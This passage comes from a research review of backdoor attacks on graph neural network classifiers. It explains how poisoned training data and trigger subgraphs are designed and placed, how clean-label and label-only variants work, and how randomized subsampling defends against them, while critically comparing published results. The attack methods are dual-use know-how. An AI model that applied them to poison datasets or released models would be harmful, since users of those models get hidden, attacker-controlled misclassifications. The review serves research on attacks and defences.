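Step 2 trains a small network to design a trigger for each subgraph that will be replaced. An attention mechanism, which weights each neighbour by its learned importance, first computes a vector $z_i$ for every node $i$ in the subgraph, reflecting the node's features and surroundings. The trigger has an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ if the cosine similarity of $W_c z_i$ and $W_c z_j$ is at least 0.5, and node $i$ receives the new features $\sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$. The attacker learns the matrices $W_c$ and $W_f$ and the vector $b_f$ once, and can then produce a different trigger for each new graph.

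To keep the change small, the attack replaces the subgraph that has the same number of nodes as the trigger and needs the fewest edge additions and deletions to match it. Even finding an exact copy of a given subgraph is NP-hard in general, so Xi and colleagues adapt a backtracking search called VF2. The search matches the trigger's nodes to the graph's nodes one at a time and abandons a partial match once it is worse than the best complete match found so far. The trigger and the choice of subgraph depend on each other, so the attack starts from a random subgraph and updates each in turn, for up to three rounds.

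The default trigger for graph classification has only three nodes. Three nodes form three pairs, so there are eight possible edge patterns and four different shapes. Most of the ways to tailor the trigger must therefore involve its node features.

#### Results

Xi and colleagues tested GTA on five graph-classification datasets. AIDS and Toxicant contain molecules, WinMal and AndroZoo contain function-call graphs of Windows and Android programs, and Fingerprint contains graphs of fingerprint shapes. They compared GTA with two simplified versions that use the same trigger for every graph. One fixes the trigger as a complete subgraph and optimises a single feature vector that all its nodes share. The other optimises the trigger's edges and each node's features.

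The table gives attack success rates when the attacker has 1% of the data from the user's task. An arrow separates the pretraining data from the user's task.

| Setting | Complete subgraph, shared features | One optimised trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinMal | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Toxicant → AIDS | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| AIDS → Toxicant | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| ChEMBL → AIDS | 92.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
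| ChEMBL → Toxicant | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |

A triangle with optimised features already succeeds at least 80% of the time. Tailoring the trigger to each graph adds 10 to 14 points over the best fixed trigger on Toxicant, but only about 2 on AIDS.

The ChEMBL rows use an off-the-shelf GNN that other researchers pretrained on 456,000 molecules. The paper's claim of over 96.4% success on such models comes from these rows. With 0.2% of the data, the success rate fell to 92.5% on Toxicant and 94.4% on AIDS, though 0.2% of AIDS is only four molecules.

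The paper's other headline result, a success rate over 91.4% with an accuracy loss under 1.4%, combines figures from different runs. The run with 91.4% success used the smallest data sample and lost 2.1 points of accuracy, while the run that lost 1.4 points succeeded 98.0% of the time.

GTA also worked when the user chose an unusual classifier. On Toxicant, with the ChEMBL model, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time with naive Bayes, 94.0% with gradient boosting and 90.1% with a random forest. Xi and colleagues suggest that most classifiers placed on top of a GNN are simple enough that graphs with similar embeddings get similar predictions. A more complex classifier might break this link, but it would be hard to train on the small datasets that lead people to use pretrained models.

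### Where to plant the trigger

GTA's search for a similar subgraph is slow on large graphs, and random placement ignores what it overwrites. As a compromise, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, run GNNExplainer on a trained GNN to rank each graph's nodes by their importance to the prediction, then plant the trigger on the least important ones. This took 0.65 seconds per graph in one experiment.

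Apart from the trigger's position, the attack uses Zhang and colleagues' default settings, including a trigger 20% the size of the average graph. The datasets are Mutagenicity (4,337 molecules) and facebook_ct1 (995 graphs of Facebook activity). The table shows the attack success rate for each position, measured on graphs from outside the target class.

| | Random nodes | Most important | Least important |
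|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| facebook_ct1, GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| facebook_ct1, GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

Choosing the least important nodes works no better than choosing random ones with GIN, but it is 3 to 5 points better with GraphSAGE, another common GNN. The effect on clean accuracy is also inconsistent. On facebook_ct1, choosing the least important nodes instead of random ones cut GIN's accuracy loss from 3.9 points to 0.5 but slightly increased GraphSAGE's.

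The main argument for this placement is stealth. Xu, Xue and Picek reason that a defender would easily notice a trigger on important nodes, but they did not test this with a detector. The argument may not hold, because their ranking describes the graph before the attack, and in a backdoored classifier the trigger itself should become the most important part of a triggered graph. Downer and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on backdoored classifiers, and it did pick out trigger nodes, so a defender with the same tool might find the trigger wherever the attacker puts it.

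### Rare shapes

In *Motif-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) ask which shape makes the best trigger. They take all eight connected patterns with three or four nodes, from a three-node path to a complete four-node subgraph, count how often each occurs in a dataset, and then try each as a trigger.

Shapes that were rare or absent in the dataset usually worked best. NCI1, a dataset of 4,110 molecules tested against cancer cells, contains no triangles and no four-node patterns with a cycle. These shapes made better triggers than the paths and stars that do occur there, which supports Zhang and colleagues' preference for triggers that are rare in clean graphs.

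DBLP, the dataset of computer science publications, is an exception. The best trigger for one GNN was a common four-node pattern without a cycle, which succeeded 67.5% of the time. The pattern occurs about 33 times per graph in the target class and 9 times elsewhere. Some of this success may not come from the backdoor, since adding a pattern typical of the target class could also mislead a clean classifier.

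From these results, Zheng and colleagues derive three rules, in order of priority. The attacker should prefer shapes absent from the data, then shapes more common in the target class than elsewhere, then shapes with more edges. A 5% sample of the data gave similar counts to the full dataset, so the attacker doesn't need much data. But the order of the rules is questionable. On DBLP, with the same GNN and random placement, attacks using the shape the rules selected succeeded only 31.6% of the time, less than half as often as attacks using the common pattern.

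#### Separating shape from position

The full attack also chooses where to place the trigger. It favours influential nodes, whereas Xu, Xue and Picek favour unimportant ones. It first shortlists the nodes with the most edges, then deletes each one in turn and measures how much the output of a substitute model changes. The trigger goes on the nodes whose deletion changes the output most.

Zheng and colleagues compared this attack with five others on four datasets and three GNNs, with triggers of at most four nodes and a poisoning rate of 10%. One of the five uses their chosen shape at random positions, which makes it possible to separate the two choices. Averaging the published success rates over the 12 combinations of dataset and GNN gives:

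| Shape | Position | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | Random | 56% |
| Random subgraph | Most important nodes, by GNNExplainer | 64% |
| Chosen motif | Random | 77% |
| Chosen motif | Influential nodes | 85% |
| GTA's trigger | Most similar subgraph | 76% |

Choosing the trigger's shape adds about 20 points, and choosing its position adds about 8. The paper's headline gain of 14.73% is in percentage points and is measured against the average of all five baselines. Compared with the best baseline, the gain is about 8 points.

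It is unclear why important nodes help here when they slightly hurt in most of Xu, Xue and Picek's experiments. Trigger size may be one reason. A trigger that covers a fifth of the graph will affect the pooled vector wherever it goes, so putting it on important nodes mainly destroys useful information, whereas a trigger of three or four nodes may have too little effect unless it sits somewhere influential. The density of the data could also matter. Zhang and colleagues' attack failed on the densest nodes of the Twitter graphs, where a dense trigger blends in, but even the best-connected atom in a molecule has only a few bonds.

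To train the substitute model for the position search, the attacker needs confidence scores from the target model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the many queries this takes could expose the attack. The search also requires the victim to have a working model that the attacker can query before the poisoned training.

#### Training with one shape and testing with another

Zheng and colleagues also trained classifiers with one motif as the trigger and tried all the others at test time, which is close to a direct test of what the classifier recognises. On AIDS, a classifier trained with triangles gave the target label to 84.1% of graphs with a triangle and 84.6% of graphs with a ring of four nodes. In both shapes, every node has two neighbours inside the trigger, which would make them hard for a message-passing GNN to distinguish. The triangle has a density of 1 and the ring 0.67, so the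 similar results suggest that node degree describes this classifier's cue better than density does.

A trigger with a different shape from the one used in training sometimes worked better than the original. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, a classifier trained with one four-node motif responded to that motif 63.3% of the time and to the complete four-node subgraph 71.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the complete subgraph containing all the other motifs. At least for triggers this small, the attacker doesn't need to reproduce the exact shape, and a defender who removes one edge may not disable the trigger.

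### Keeping the altered graph plausible

GTA sets node features to whatever values serve the attack, and some of these may be impossible in real data. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, try to prevent this. Their attack, ABARC, changes no edges when it attacks a graph classifier. It picks a fifth of the graph's nodes at random and changes their features. Each feature starts from its average over the graph and then moves upwards as far as three limits allow:

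- The cosine similarity between the graph's features before and after the change must stay above a threshold, 0.5 by default.
- The new value must lie within the range of values that the feature already takes.
- The new value must have the right type, so an atomic number, for example, must be a whole number.

The paper's example is a molecule with ten atoms, each described by its atomic number, valence and two coordinates. ABARC selects two atoms and gives both atomic number 6, valence 1 and the position (15.64, 9.03). Each value is within its limits, but the molecule now has two atoms in the same place. A similarity threshold of 0.5 is also loose, because it allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between the old and new feature vectors. Making the threshold stricter lowered the success rate. The researchers concede that ABARC cannot reach a high success rate if the altered molecule has to obey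 the rules of chemical bonding.

ABARC succeeded on 96.4% to 100% of triggered graphs across AIDS, PROTEINS and Fingerprint, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.64 points. GTA reached 97.6% to 100% in the same experiments, so the limits barely reduced the attack's success and did not improve it. These differences amount to very few graphs. On PROTEINS, the percentages correspond to 56 triggered graphs, so 96.4% and 100% are two graphs apart.

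Dong, Li and colleagues justify leaving edges alone partly by testing a version of GTA that changes only edges, which succeeded just 48% to 84% of the time. They conclude that changing a subgraph's edges is not enough. However, in the same table, Zhang and colleagues' attack, which also changes only edges, succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The weak result may therefore be due more to that version of GTA than to the restriction to edges.

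A stricter approach is to allow only changes that the attacker could make to the real object. Xi and colleagues did this for Android apps. They let GTA add function calls that have no effect, but not remove existing calls. They then rebuilt the apps from the altered graphs, installed them, and checked that they still worked. When the attack could change only edges, its success rate was 94.3% under these rules and 97.2% without them. The dataset has 211 apps, half of them used for the downstream task, so the difference is about three apps. This approach is harder to apply to other kinds of data, because an attacker can't easily edit a fingerprint, and there is no general way to check that a compound exists for a given molecular graph.

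### Triggers that resemble ordinary subgraphs

Rare shapes make strong triggers, but they also make poisoned graphs look unusual. Yang and colleagues' survey describes this trade-off in general terms, explaining that a model learns a prominent trigger quickly, while a weaker one is harder to detect and interferes less with what the model learns about normal graphs.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stealthy Yet Effective* that earlier attacks on graph classifiers create structural anomalies, because rare subgraphs stand out from the rest of the data, and semantic anomalies, because a graph with a changed label no longer matches its class. A model trained to detect anomalies can use either kind to find the poisoned graphs.

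Their attack, DPSBA, is designed to avoid both. It leaves the labels correct and learns its triggers through adversarial training, in which one network generates triggers while others, called discriminators, are trained to detect abnormalities in the resulting graphs. The trigger network has to produce subgraphs that the discriminators classify as normal and that still lead to the target label. This goes against Zheng and colleagues' first rule, which is to use shapes that never occur in the data. Wang, Sun and colleagues report high success rates and a better balance between effectiveness and detectability than earlier attacks achieved. A detector that works differently from the discriminators could still catch the triggers, since adversarial training only teaches the trigger network to avoid what its own discriminators detect.

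Attacks on models that label single nodes have developed in a similar way. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) reports that UGBA generates a separate trigger for each node and that DPGBA trains its triggers against a detector of out-of-distribution data.

An attacker can also be more selective about which graphs to poison. *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* (2025) prioritizes the poisoned graphs that most influence training, so it needs fewer of them for the same success rate. It selects them using "forgetting events", moments in training when a model gets an example wrong after previously getting it right.

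### Several triggers in one classifier

All of these attacks have a single target label, but Khan and colleagues' BadImplant has a separate one for each of its triggers. For each trigger, it poisons the same share of graphs from every class except that trigger's target class. BadImplant attaches its triggers as new nodes, and using up to five connecting edges instead of one made almost no difference.

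The attack scaled well to all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the researchers converted into graphs. With a trigger for every class, the average success rate was 99.87%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points. However, the classifier's accuracy was only 52.6% before the attack.

For comparison, Khan and colleagues planted three triggers by overwriting. On CIFAR-10 this worked almost as well, with success rates of at least 99%. On the handwritten digits, the three success rates were only 2.5%, 21.9% and 78.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 18.1%.

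Something other than interference between the triggers may have gone wrong here. The three success rates add up to about 100%, as they would if the classifier mostly ignored which trigger was present and often gave the third target label. Interference alone doesn't easily explain the loss of clean accuracy, because more than 85% of the training graphs were still clean. A failed training run would produce the same pattern, so this result is weak evidence that adding nodes is better than overwriting. The Reddit datasets give a fairer comparison, because overwriting barely affected clean accuracy there, but the triggers still worked less well than with added nodes.

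On datasets with node features, BadImplant assigns random features to each trigger's nodes, and these features alone can be enough for the classifier to tell triggers apart. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the trigger density was set to 100%, which made all three triggers complete subgraphs of the same size. Each trigger still produced its own target label 99.92% of the time, even though their shapes were identical.

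Adding nodes preserves the original graph, but the trigger can still stand out. In the larger Reddit dataset, the default trigger adds nearly a third to the average graph's 457 edges and is far denser than the discussion graph around it. Khan and colleagues found that larger triggers needed a lower density to work well on this dataset. Triggers with 20% of the average number of nodes did best at densities of 2% to 10%, while those with 5% did best at 10% to 20%.

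They also compared random attachment with attachment to nodes chosen by degree or similarity, and they recommend random attachment. The comparison is supposed to use the larger Reddit dataset, but its figures for random attachment match the paper's CIFAR-10 results. In the main results for that Reddit dataset, random attachment has about the same success rate as the other strategies and reduces clean accuracy less.

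#### Splitting a trigger among clients

Federated training gives an attacker another way to use several subgraphs. Many clients train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a server, which combines them, so no one else sees a client's training graphs. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) splits the trigger among several malicious clients. Each plants only its own piece, and the attacker combines the pieces at test time. As in GTA, a trained generator adapts the trigger to each graph, but this one learns the trigger's location as well as its shape. The paper also proposes a certified defence, which has a mathematical guarantee.

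### Comparing the success rates

The table lists results without any defence. The ranges cover the datasets and models named in each paper's main experiments.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Trigger | Labels changed | ASR | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Some training data | One random subgraph | Yes | 75–82% | Bitcoin, Twitter, COLLAB |
| GTA, Xi and colleagues | To release a pretrained GNN, and a small sample of the user's data | Edges and features tailored to each graph | No | 91–100% | AIDS, Toxicant, WinMal |
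| Xu, Xue and Picek | Some training data and a trained GNN to explain | Random subgraph on the least important nodes | Yes | 70–100% | Mutagenicity, facebook_ct1 |
| Motif-Backdoor, Zheng and colleagues | Some training data and the model's confidence scores | Rare motif on influential nodes | Yes | 65–100% | PROTEINS, AIDS, NCI1, DBLP |
| ABARC, Dong, Li and colleagues | 1% of the data | Altered node features | Yes | 96–100% | AIDS, PROTEINS, Fingerprint |
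| BadImplant, Khan and colleagues | Some training data | Added subgraphs, one per target label | Yes | 89–100% | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Enzymes, two Reddit datasets |

These success rates can't be used to rank the attacks. Two papers tested the random-subgraph attack on the AIDS dataset with the same type of GNN. Dong, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 98%, while Zheng and colleagues measured 49%, even though Zheng's group poisoned 10% of the training set and Dong and Li's group poisoned at most 1% of the data. Differences in trigger size or implementation may explain the gap.

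GTA's results vary just as much. It nearly always succeeds on the AIDS dataset in its original paper, but in Zheng and colleagues' tests its success rate there ranges from 48% to 99%, depending on the GNN. Those tests use GTA only to make triggers for poisoned training data, so the attacker lacks the control over the released model that the attacker has in the original paper.

The papers also count success differently. Zhang and colleagues and Xu, Xue and Picek leave out test graphs that already belong to the target class, while Khan and colleagues include them. None of the rates in the table is corrected for triggered graphs that a clean classifier would also have given the target label.

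## Attacks that leave the labels unchanged

A clean-label attack plants the trigger only in training graphs that already belong to the target class. This suits an attacker who can contribute graphs but can't change the labels, and it avoids the mismatched labels that an anomaly detector could find. Clean-label attacks also help show the effect of a false label, which Zhang and colleagues could not isolate with their controls.

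Clean-label attacks are difficult because the model can learn the correct labels without using the trigger. The classifier can usually recognise a genuine Twitter account from its ordinary features, even when the account has a planted subgraph. With the pushes from the toy calculation for the Twitter data, 49 triggered genuine accounts give a total push of 9.8 towards using the trigger, compared with 24.2 in the relabelling attack. A better classifier, which gave the correct label a probability of 0.95, would cut the clean-label total to about 2.5 and leave the relabelling total at about 24. Clean-label attacks should therefore be hardest against accurate classifiers. They can still work, because cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero and, if the trigger is rare, few clean graphs push against using it.

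According to Xu and Picek (2022) in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry had already found in 2018 that poisoning only the target class in image classifiers, with no further changes, made the attack ineffective.

### Random subgraphs with true labels

Xu and Picek tried the simple version on graphs anyway, using Zhang and colleagues' random subgraph at its default size and density, with a poisoning rate of 10%. On MUTAG, which has only 188 molecules, the attack succeeded on 85% to 88% of triggered graphs from outside the target class. On NCI1 it succeeded on about 98%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

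Xu and Picek suggest that a GNN learns several characteristic subgraphs for each class and learns the trigger as another one, even when it is redundant. They did not test this explanation or check how a clean classifier labels the same triggered graphs. That check matters on NCI1 because the trigger puts about 12 edges among six atoms, in molecules that have 32 edges on average, and a clean classifier might well misclassify such a molecule.

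Two later groups measured much lower success rates. In *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, Sun and Dai (2025) compared their attack with Xu and Picek's on five datasets with node attributes, at a poisoning rate of 3%. Xu and Picek's random subgraphs succeeded only 20% to 58% of the time. Sun and Dai attribute this to the triggers carrying structure but no node features, while a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, relies heavily on features such as atom type.

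This is probably only part of the explanation, since Xu and Picek also attacked a GCN on NCI1. The lower poisoning rate and the design of the network may also have contributed. A GCN scales down each neighbour's contribution according to the degrees of both nodes, and Sun and Dai's version then takes the mean of the node vectors. Both steps tend to hide changes in density, which the Twitter classifier seemed to use as a cue.

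In 2024, Meguro, Kato and colleagues argued in *Gradient-Based Clean Label Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks* that the original success rates were too high for another reason. The model assigns some graphs in the target class to the other class. Planting a trigger in one of these graphs has much the same effect as relabelling, because the model gives the true label a low probability. Meguro and colleagues therefore let the attacker poison only graphs that the attacker's own model classifies correctly. Under this rule, random subgraphs succeeded 13% to 51% of the time on four datasets, at poisoning rates of up to 10%.

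However, they also changed the definition of success. A triggered graph counts only if a clean model classified the original graph correctly. On NCI1, a clean GCN misclassified about 35% of graphs, and the attack changed the prediction for 37% of the rest. If the misclassified graphs stay misclassified, the usual definition would give a success rate of about 59%. Sun and Dai measured 58% on the same dataset without restricting which graphs they poisoned. The poisoning rates differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the new definition explains some of the drop. Neither change easily explains the gap between 58% and the original 98%.

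Meguro and colleagues also designed a stronger attack that adapts the trigger to each graph. It pairs a target-class graph with one from the other class, then uses the gradients of the attacker's model to choose which edges to add or remove to bring their embeddings closest together. When the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's model, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against a GCN on NCI1 and 69% against a GIN, and accuracy fell by about 3 points. The attack selects the non-target graphs that the model classified with the least confidence, so these rates are for relatively easy cases.

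None of these three papers compares its attack with a label-changing one on the same data, but results from other papers allow a rough comparison. On Mutagenicity, Xu, Xue and Picek's random placement with changed labels succeeded 80% of the time against GraphSAGE and 98% against GIN, while the clean-label version reached 57% against Sun and Dai's GCN. On AIDS, two papers measured success rates of 49% and 98% with changed labels, and Sun and Dai measured 20% with unchanged labels. Because the networks and poisoning rates differ, these results are reliable only as evidence that leaving the labels unchanged lowers the success rate, not of how much.

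### A rare kind of node as the trigger

Sun and Dai's own attack, SCLBA, replaces the random subgraph with a semantic trigger, meaning a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Here it is a type of node, such as a particular chemical element. The attacker wants a type that the model won't associate with the other class, and chooses it as follows:

1. For every node in every non-target training graph, compute the degree centrality, which is the node's degree divided by the number of other nodes in the graph.
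2. Add up these values for each node type.
3. Choose the type with the lowest total.

This mostly selects the node type that is rarest outside the target class, because the values are summed, not averaged. The attacker then picks some target-class graphs and changes one to three random nodes in each to that type, leaving all edges and labels unchanged. Making the same change at test time activates the backdoor.

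With one trigger node and a poisoning rate of 3%, SCLBA succeeded 86% to 99% of the time on the five datasets. With three trigger nodes, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. The abstract's figure of nearly 99% for poisoning rates below 3% is too high, because success ranged from 72% to 99% at 1%, the only lower rate tested.

The toy calculation suggests why this works so much better than a random subgraph. A GCN has separate input weights for each node type. If a type appears almost only in poisoned graphs, nearly every training example that affects its weights has the target label, so the updates to those weights are small but go in the same direction. No weights are specific to the density of a random subgraph, so any change that makes the model more sensitive to density also affects its predictions for clean graphs.

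The results still need a control, because Sun and Dai don't report how often a clean model gives the target label to the altered graphs. The selection rule uses only non-target graphs, so it may choose a type that is common in the target class. A clean classifier would then already treat that type as evidence for the target label. On BZR_MD, a set of molecules that bind to a brain receptor, the attack had a 72% success rate at a poisoning rate of 1%. The dataset has about 245 training graphs, so 1% means two or three graphs with one altered atom each. A clean GCN's accuracy on this dataset was 74%, so many of the successes could be ordinary errors.

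On some datasets, the change is also larger than it sounds. In one, each graph is a tweet whose nodes are words and emoticons. These graphs have four nodes on average, so three trigger nodes replace most of a typical tweet. In molecules, the new atom keeps the old atom's bonds, which may be more than its element can form.

### Making the model rely on the trigger

In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027) try to measure whether a model ignores triggers under true labels. They designed their method, BA-Logic, for models that label single nodes and tested it mostly on that task, but also on whole graphs.

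They first took existing attacks and allowed them to poison only nodes of the target class. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, GTA then succeeded 38% of the time and UGBA 71%. Poisoning 300 nodes instead of 100 raised no attack's success rate by even one point. On Cora, another citation network, they listed the three nodes that mattered most to the model's prediction for each poisoned node, and calculated what share of them belonged to the trigger:

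| Attack, with labels unchanged | Trigger's share of the top three nodes | ASR on Cora (GCN) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 12% | 18% |
| GTA | 21% | 32% |
| DPGBA | 34% | 60% |
| UGBA | 42% | 68% |

The two columns rise together, which is consistent with the model learning to classify the poisoned nodes from their ordinary neighbours. This pattern doesn't establish the cause, because a trigger that fails to influence the model will score low on both measures.

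Zhang, Ma and Dai also prove an upper limit on the probability that the model assigns a triggered node $v$ to the target class:

$$P\big(f(v)=y_t\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{k\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma\right)^2\lVert W\mu_t - W\mu_v\rVert_2^2}{2dS^2\lVert W\rVert_2^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of important neighbours and $\gamma$, which must be below one half, is the share of them that belong to the trigger. The vectors $\mu_t$ and $\mu_v$ are the average features of the target class and of the node's own class, $W$ is the model's weight matrix, and each of the $d$ features has a size of at most $S$. The limit falls as the trigger's share falls, but it is loose. With three important neighbours, it is at least about 22%, even if none belongs to the trigger and the classes are as far apart as the features allow, whereas the random-subgraph attack succeeded on at most 0.02% of nodes in Arxiv,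 the largest citation network in the main comparison.

BA-Logic tackles the problem in two ways. It poisons the target-class nodes that a clean model is least certain about, where ordinary features leave more of the loss unexplained. These are close to the examples that Meguro and colleagues exclude, although their labels are true. BA-Logic also trains a network to generate triggers, with a loss that penalises any trigger whose importance doesn't exceed that of the clean nodes by a margin $T$:

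$$L_A = \sum_v \max\left(0,\; T - \Big(\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{trigger}} S_g - \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{clean}} S_c\Big)\right)$$

The importance $S_g$ or $S_c$ of a node measures how strongly the target-class score responds to small changes in that node's features. The attacker computes it on a substitute model, and alternates between training that model on the poisoned data and training the trigger generator.

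On four node-labelling datasets, BA-Logic succeeded 95% to 100% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. When it attacks whole-graph classifiers, the trigger replaces some of the graph's nodes, and the loss compares the trigger's nodes with all the others. Averaged over three types of GNN, this version succeeded 92% of the time on MUTAG, 96% on NCI1 and 90% on PROTEINS. SCLBA reached 89%, 94% and 68% in the same comparison.

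The whole-graph evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The backdoored MUTAG classifiers had an accuracy of about 61%, while always guessing the larger class would give 66%. TRAP, one of the attacks compared, normally changes labels, but it is unclear whether it could do so here. Four of the success rates listed for TRAP and for Meguro and colleagues' attack also match, to two decimal places, those of two unrelated attacks on edge prediction. This looks like a copying error, so these results don't show how BA-Logic compares with a label-changing attack.

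NCI1 is the one dataset that all four papers on clean-label graph classification use:

| Attack on NCI1, with true labels | Poisoning rate | GNN | ASR | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph, Xu and Picek | 10% | GCN / GIN | 98% / 98% | 0.9 / 1.0 |
| Random subgraph, rerun by Sun and Dai | 3% | GCN | 58% | 0.4 |
| Random subgraph, rerun by Meguro and colleagues | 10% | GCN / GIN | 37% / 48% | 0.1 / 2.0 |
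| Adapted edges, Meguro and colleagues | 10% | GCN / GIN | 61% / 69% | 3.0 / 2.9 |
| SCLBA, one node, Sun and Dai | 3% | GCN | 96% | 0.0 |
| SCLBA, three nodes, Sun and Dai | 3% | GCN | 99.6% | −0.4 |
| BA-Logic, Zhang, Ma and Dai | Not listed | Mean of three | 96% | Not listed |

### Changing only the labels

The reverse attack changes the labels and leaves the training graphs untouched. It suits someone who works for a data-labelling contractor, and the changed labels can pass for ordinary labelling mistakes.

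*A Semantic Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Dai, Xiong and Cao, 2023) describes an attack on classifiers of whole graphs. In its example from the AIDS dataset, the trigger is bromine. The attacker finds molecules outside the target class that already contain bromine, ranks them with a scoring model and gives the top ones the target label. At poisoning rates below 5%, the attack succeeded on about 99.9% of test graphs that naturally contained the trigger and on more than 82% of graphs into which the researchers had inserted it.

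This is the closest label-changing counterpart to SCLBA, which kept the true labels, altered one atom and succeeded on 98% of AIDS graphs at a poisoning rate of 3%. False labels therefore seem to offer little or no advantage when the trigger is a rare node type, though the two papers may have used different elements. Ordinary users will also set off a natural trigger by accident, which is a drawback for the attacker. A buyer whose test data included enough molecules with bromine would see the errors.

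Dai and Sun (2024), in *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only*, apply the same idea to single nodes. They select the features whose average in the target class most exceeds the average over all nodes, then relabel the non-target nodes with the highest values of those features. To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets these features to the largest values found in the graph. They report a success rate of up to 99% in one place and 97% in another, with fewer than 5% of labels changed. Because the chosen features are already typical of the target class, raising them would probably mislead a clean model too, so some of that success may not come from the backdoor.

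### What a true label contributes

Both kinds of attack produce training data in which graphs with the trigger nearly always have the target label. A clean-label attacker adds the trigger to graphs that already have that label, while a label-only attacker relabels graphs that already contain the trigger. The classifier trains only on the resulting pairs of graphs and labels. Each pair has more influence on the classifier if its label is false, but an attack with a distinctive enough trigger can succeed without false labels.

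The attacker still needs the labels. Without labels on the poisoned molecules, SCLBA would only make a rare element slightly more common in the data, and nothing would connect that element to any class.

Contrastive learning, which trains a GNN without labels, is a partial exception. The training procedure makes two randomly altered copies of a graph and adjusts the network until each node has similar embeddings in both. Yang and colleagues describe an attack that connects trigger nodes to nodes of the target class. Some copies lose these connections and others keep them, so the network learns to give the trigger an embedding like that of the target class. The attacker still has to know which nodes belong to that class, and the trigger leads to a label only after someone trains a classifier on the embeddings. During training, the embedding from the other copy serves as the training target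 in place of a label. In a text-guided graph generator with the trigger in the caption, the caption and the graph form a similar pair.

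## Detecting and removing backdoors in graph classifiers

A defender can act on the training data, the trained classifier, or the graph being classified, depending on which of these they have access to. A bank that downloads a pretrained fraud detector never sees the training graphs, while a platform that crowdsources its data can inspect every graph before training. Defences that stop existing attacks often fail against attacks designed to evade them, so it matters whether anyone has tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it.

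### Voting on random parts of a graph

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence alongside their random-subgraph attack. It is called randomized subsampling, and it has the classifier vote on many incomplete copies of the graph:

1. Pick 10% of the graph's node pairs at random, keep any edges between them and delete all other edges.
2. Recompute node features that depend on the edges, such as degree, and let the classifier label the result.
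3. Repeat this 100 times and return the most common label.

Most copies contain little or none of a small trigger, so the trigger can change only a few votes. Each graph therefore has a certified trigger size that can be calculated, which is the largest number of nodes a trigger can have and still be guaranteed not to change the result.

Suppose the graph has $s$ node pairs and each copy keeps $z$ of them. A trigger with $T$ nodes changes at most $R = T(T-1)/2$ pairs. The probability that a copy misses all the changed pairs is $\binom{s-R}{z}/\binom{s}{z}$, and such a copy looks the same with or without the trigger, so it gets the same label. The trigger can therefore reduce the winning label's probability by at most one minus this value. If the winning label had a probability of at least $\underline{p}$ before the attack, it keeps its majority as long as

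$$\binom{s-R}{z} > (1.5-\underline{p})\binom{s}{z}$$

The certified trigger size is the largest $T$ that satisfies this.

A graph with 63 nodes, the average in the Twitter data, has 1,953 node pairs, and each copy keeps 196 of them. If $\underline{p}$ is 0.9, certification requires the probability that a copy contains none of the changed pairs to be above 0.6. This probability is 0.73 for a trigger of three nodes (three pairs) and 0.53 for four nodes (six pairs), so the certified size is three nodes. The default Twitter trigger has 13 nodes and 78 pairs, and a copy contains none of those pairs only about 0.02% of the time.

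A larger majority in the vote would hardly increase the certified size. Zhang and colleagues estimate $\underline{p}$ from the 100 votes at 99.9% confidence, so even a unanimous vote gives only about 0.93. With these settings, the certified size can't exceed three nodes for a graph of any size. Certifying a 13-node trigger in the Twitter example would require each copy to keep at most 16 of the 1,953 pairs, even if $\underline{p}$ were 1.

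The derivation assumes nothing about the classifier, so the guarantee also holds for one with a backdoor. However, the guarantee only ensures that adding the trigger won't change the label. That label may already be wrong, since poisoned training also made the Twitter classifier accept more fake accounts that had no trigger.

#### Results beyond the guarantee

The defence can still work on triggers that are too large to certify. On Twitter, with the 13-node trigger, it lowered the attack success rate by 0.39 and accuracy on clean graphs by only 0.02. With a 19-node trigger (30% of the average graph size), however, the success rate fell by less than 0.01. A copy keeps about 8 of the smaller trigger's node pairs and about 17 of the larger one's, and 17 may be enough for the classifier to respond to.

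The classifier must also train on subsampled graphs. When Zhang and colleagues skipped this step, clean accuracy was 0.48 and the attack success rate was 0.97, compared with 0.71 and 0.35 when they included it. Without this step, the training data included no graphs with nine-tenths of their edges missing, and the classifier seems to have given nearly all such graphs the target label.

Zhang and colleagues did not design an attack against this defence, but their results suggest that an attacker who knew about it could evade it by using a larger trigger. Downer and colleagues report that TRAP, an attack that uses gradients to choose which edges to change in each graph, kept a high success rate under subsampling on most datasets in its developers' tests, while the defence greatly reduced clean accuracy.

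### Voting on fixed parts of a graph
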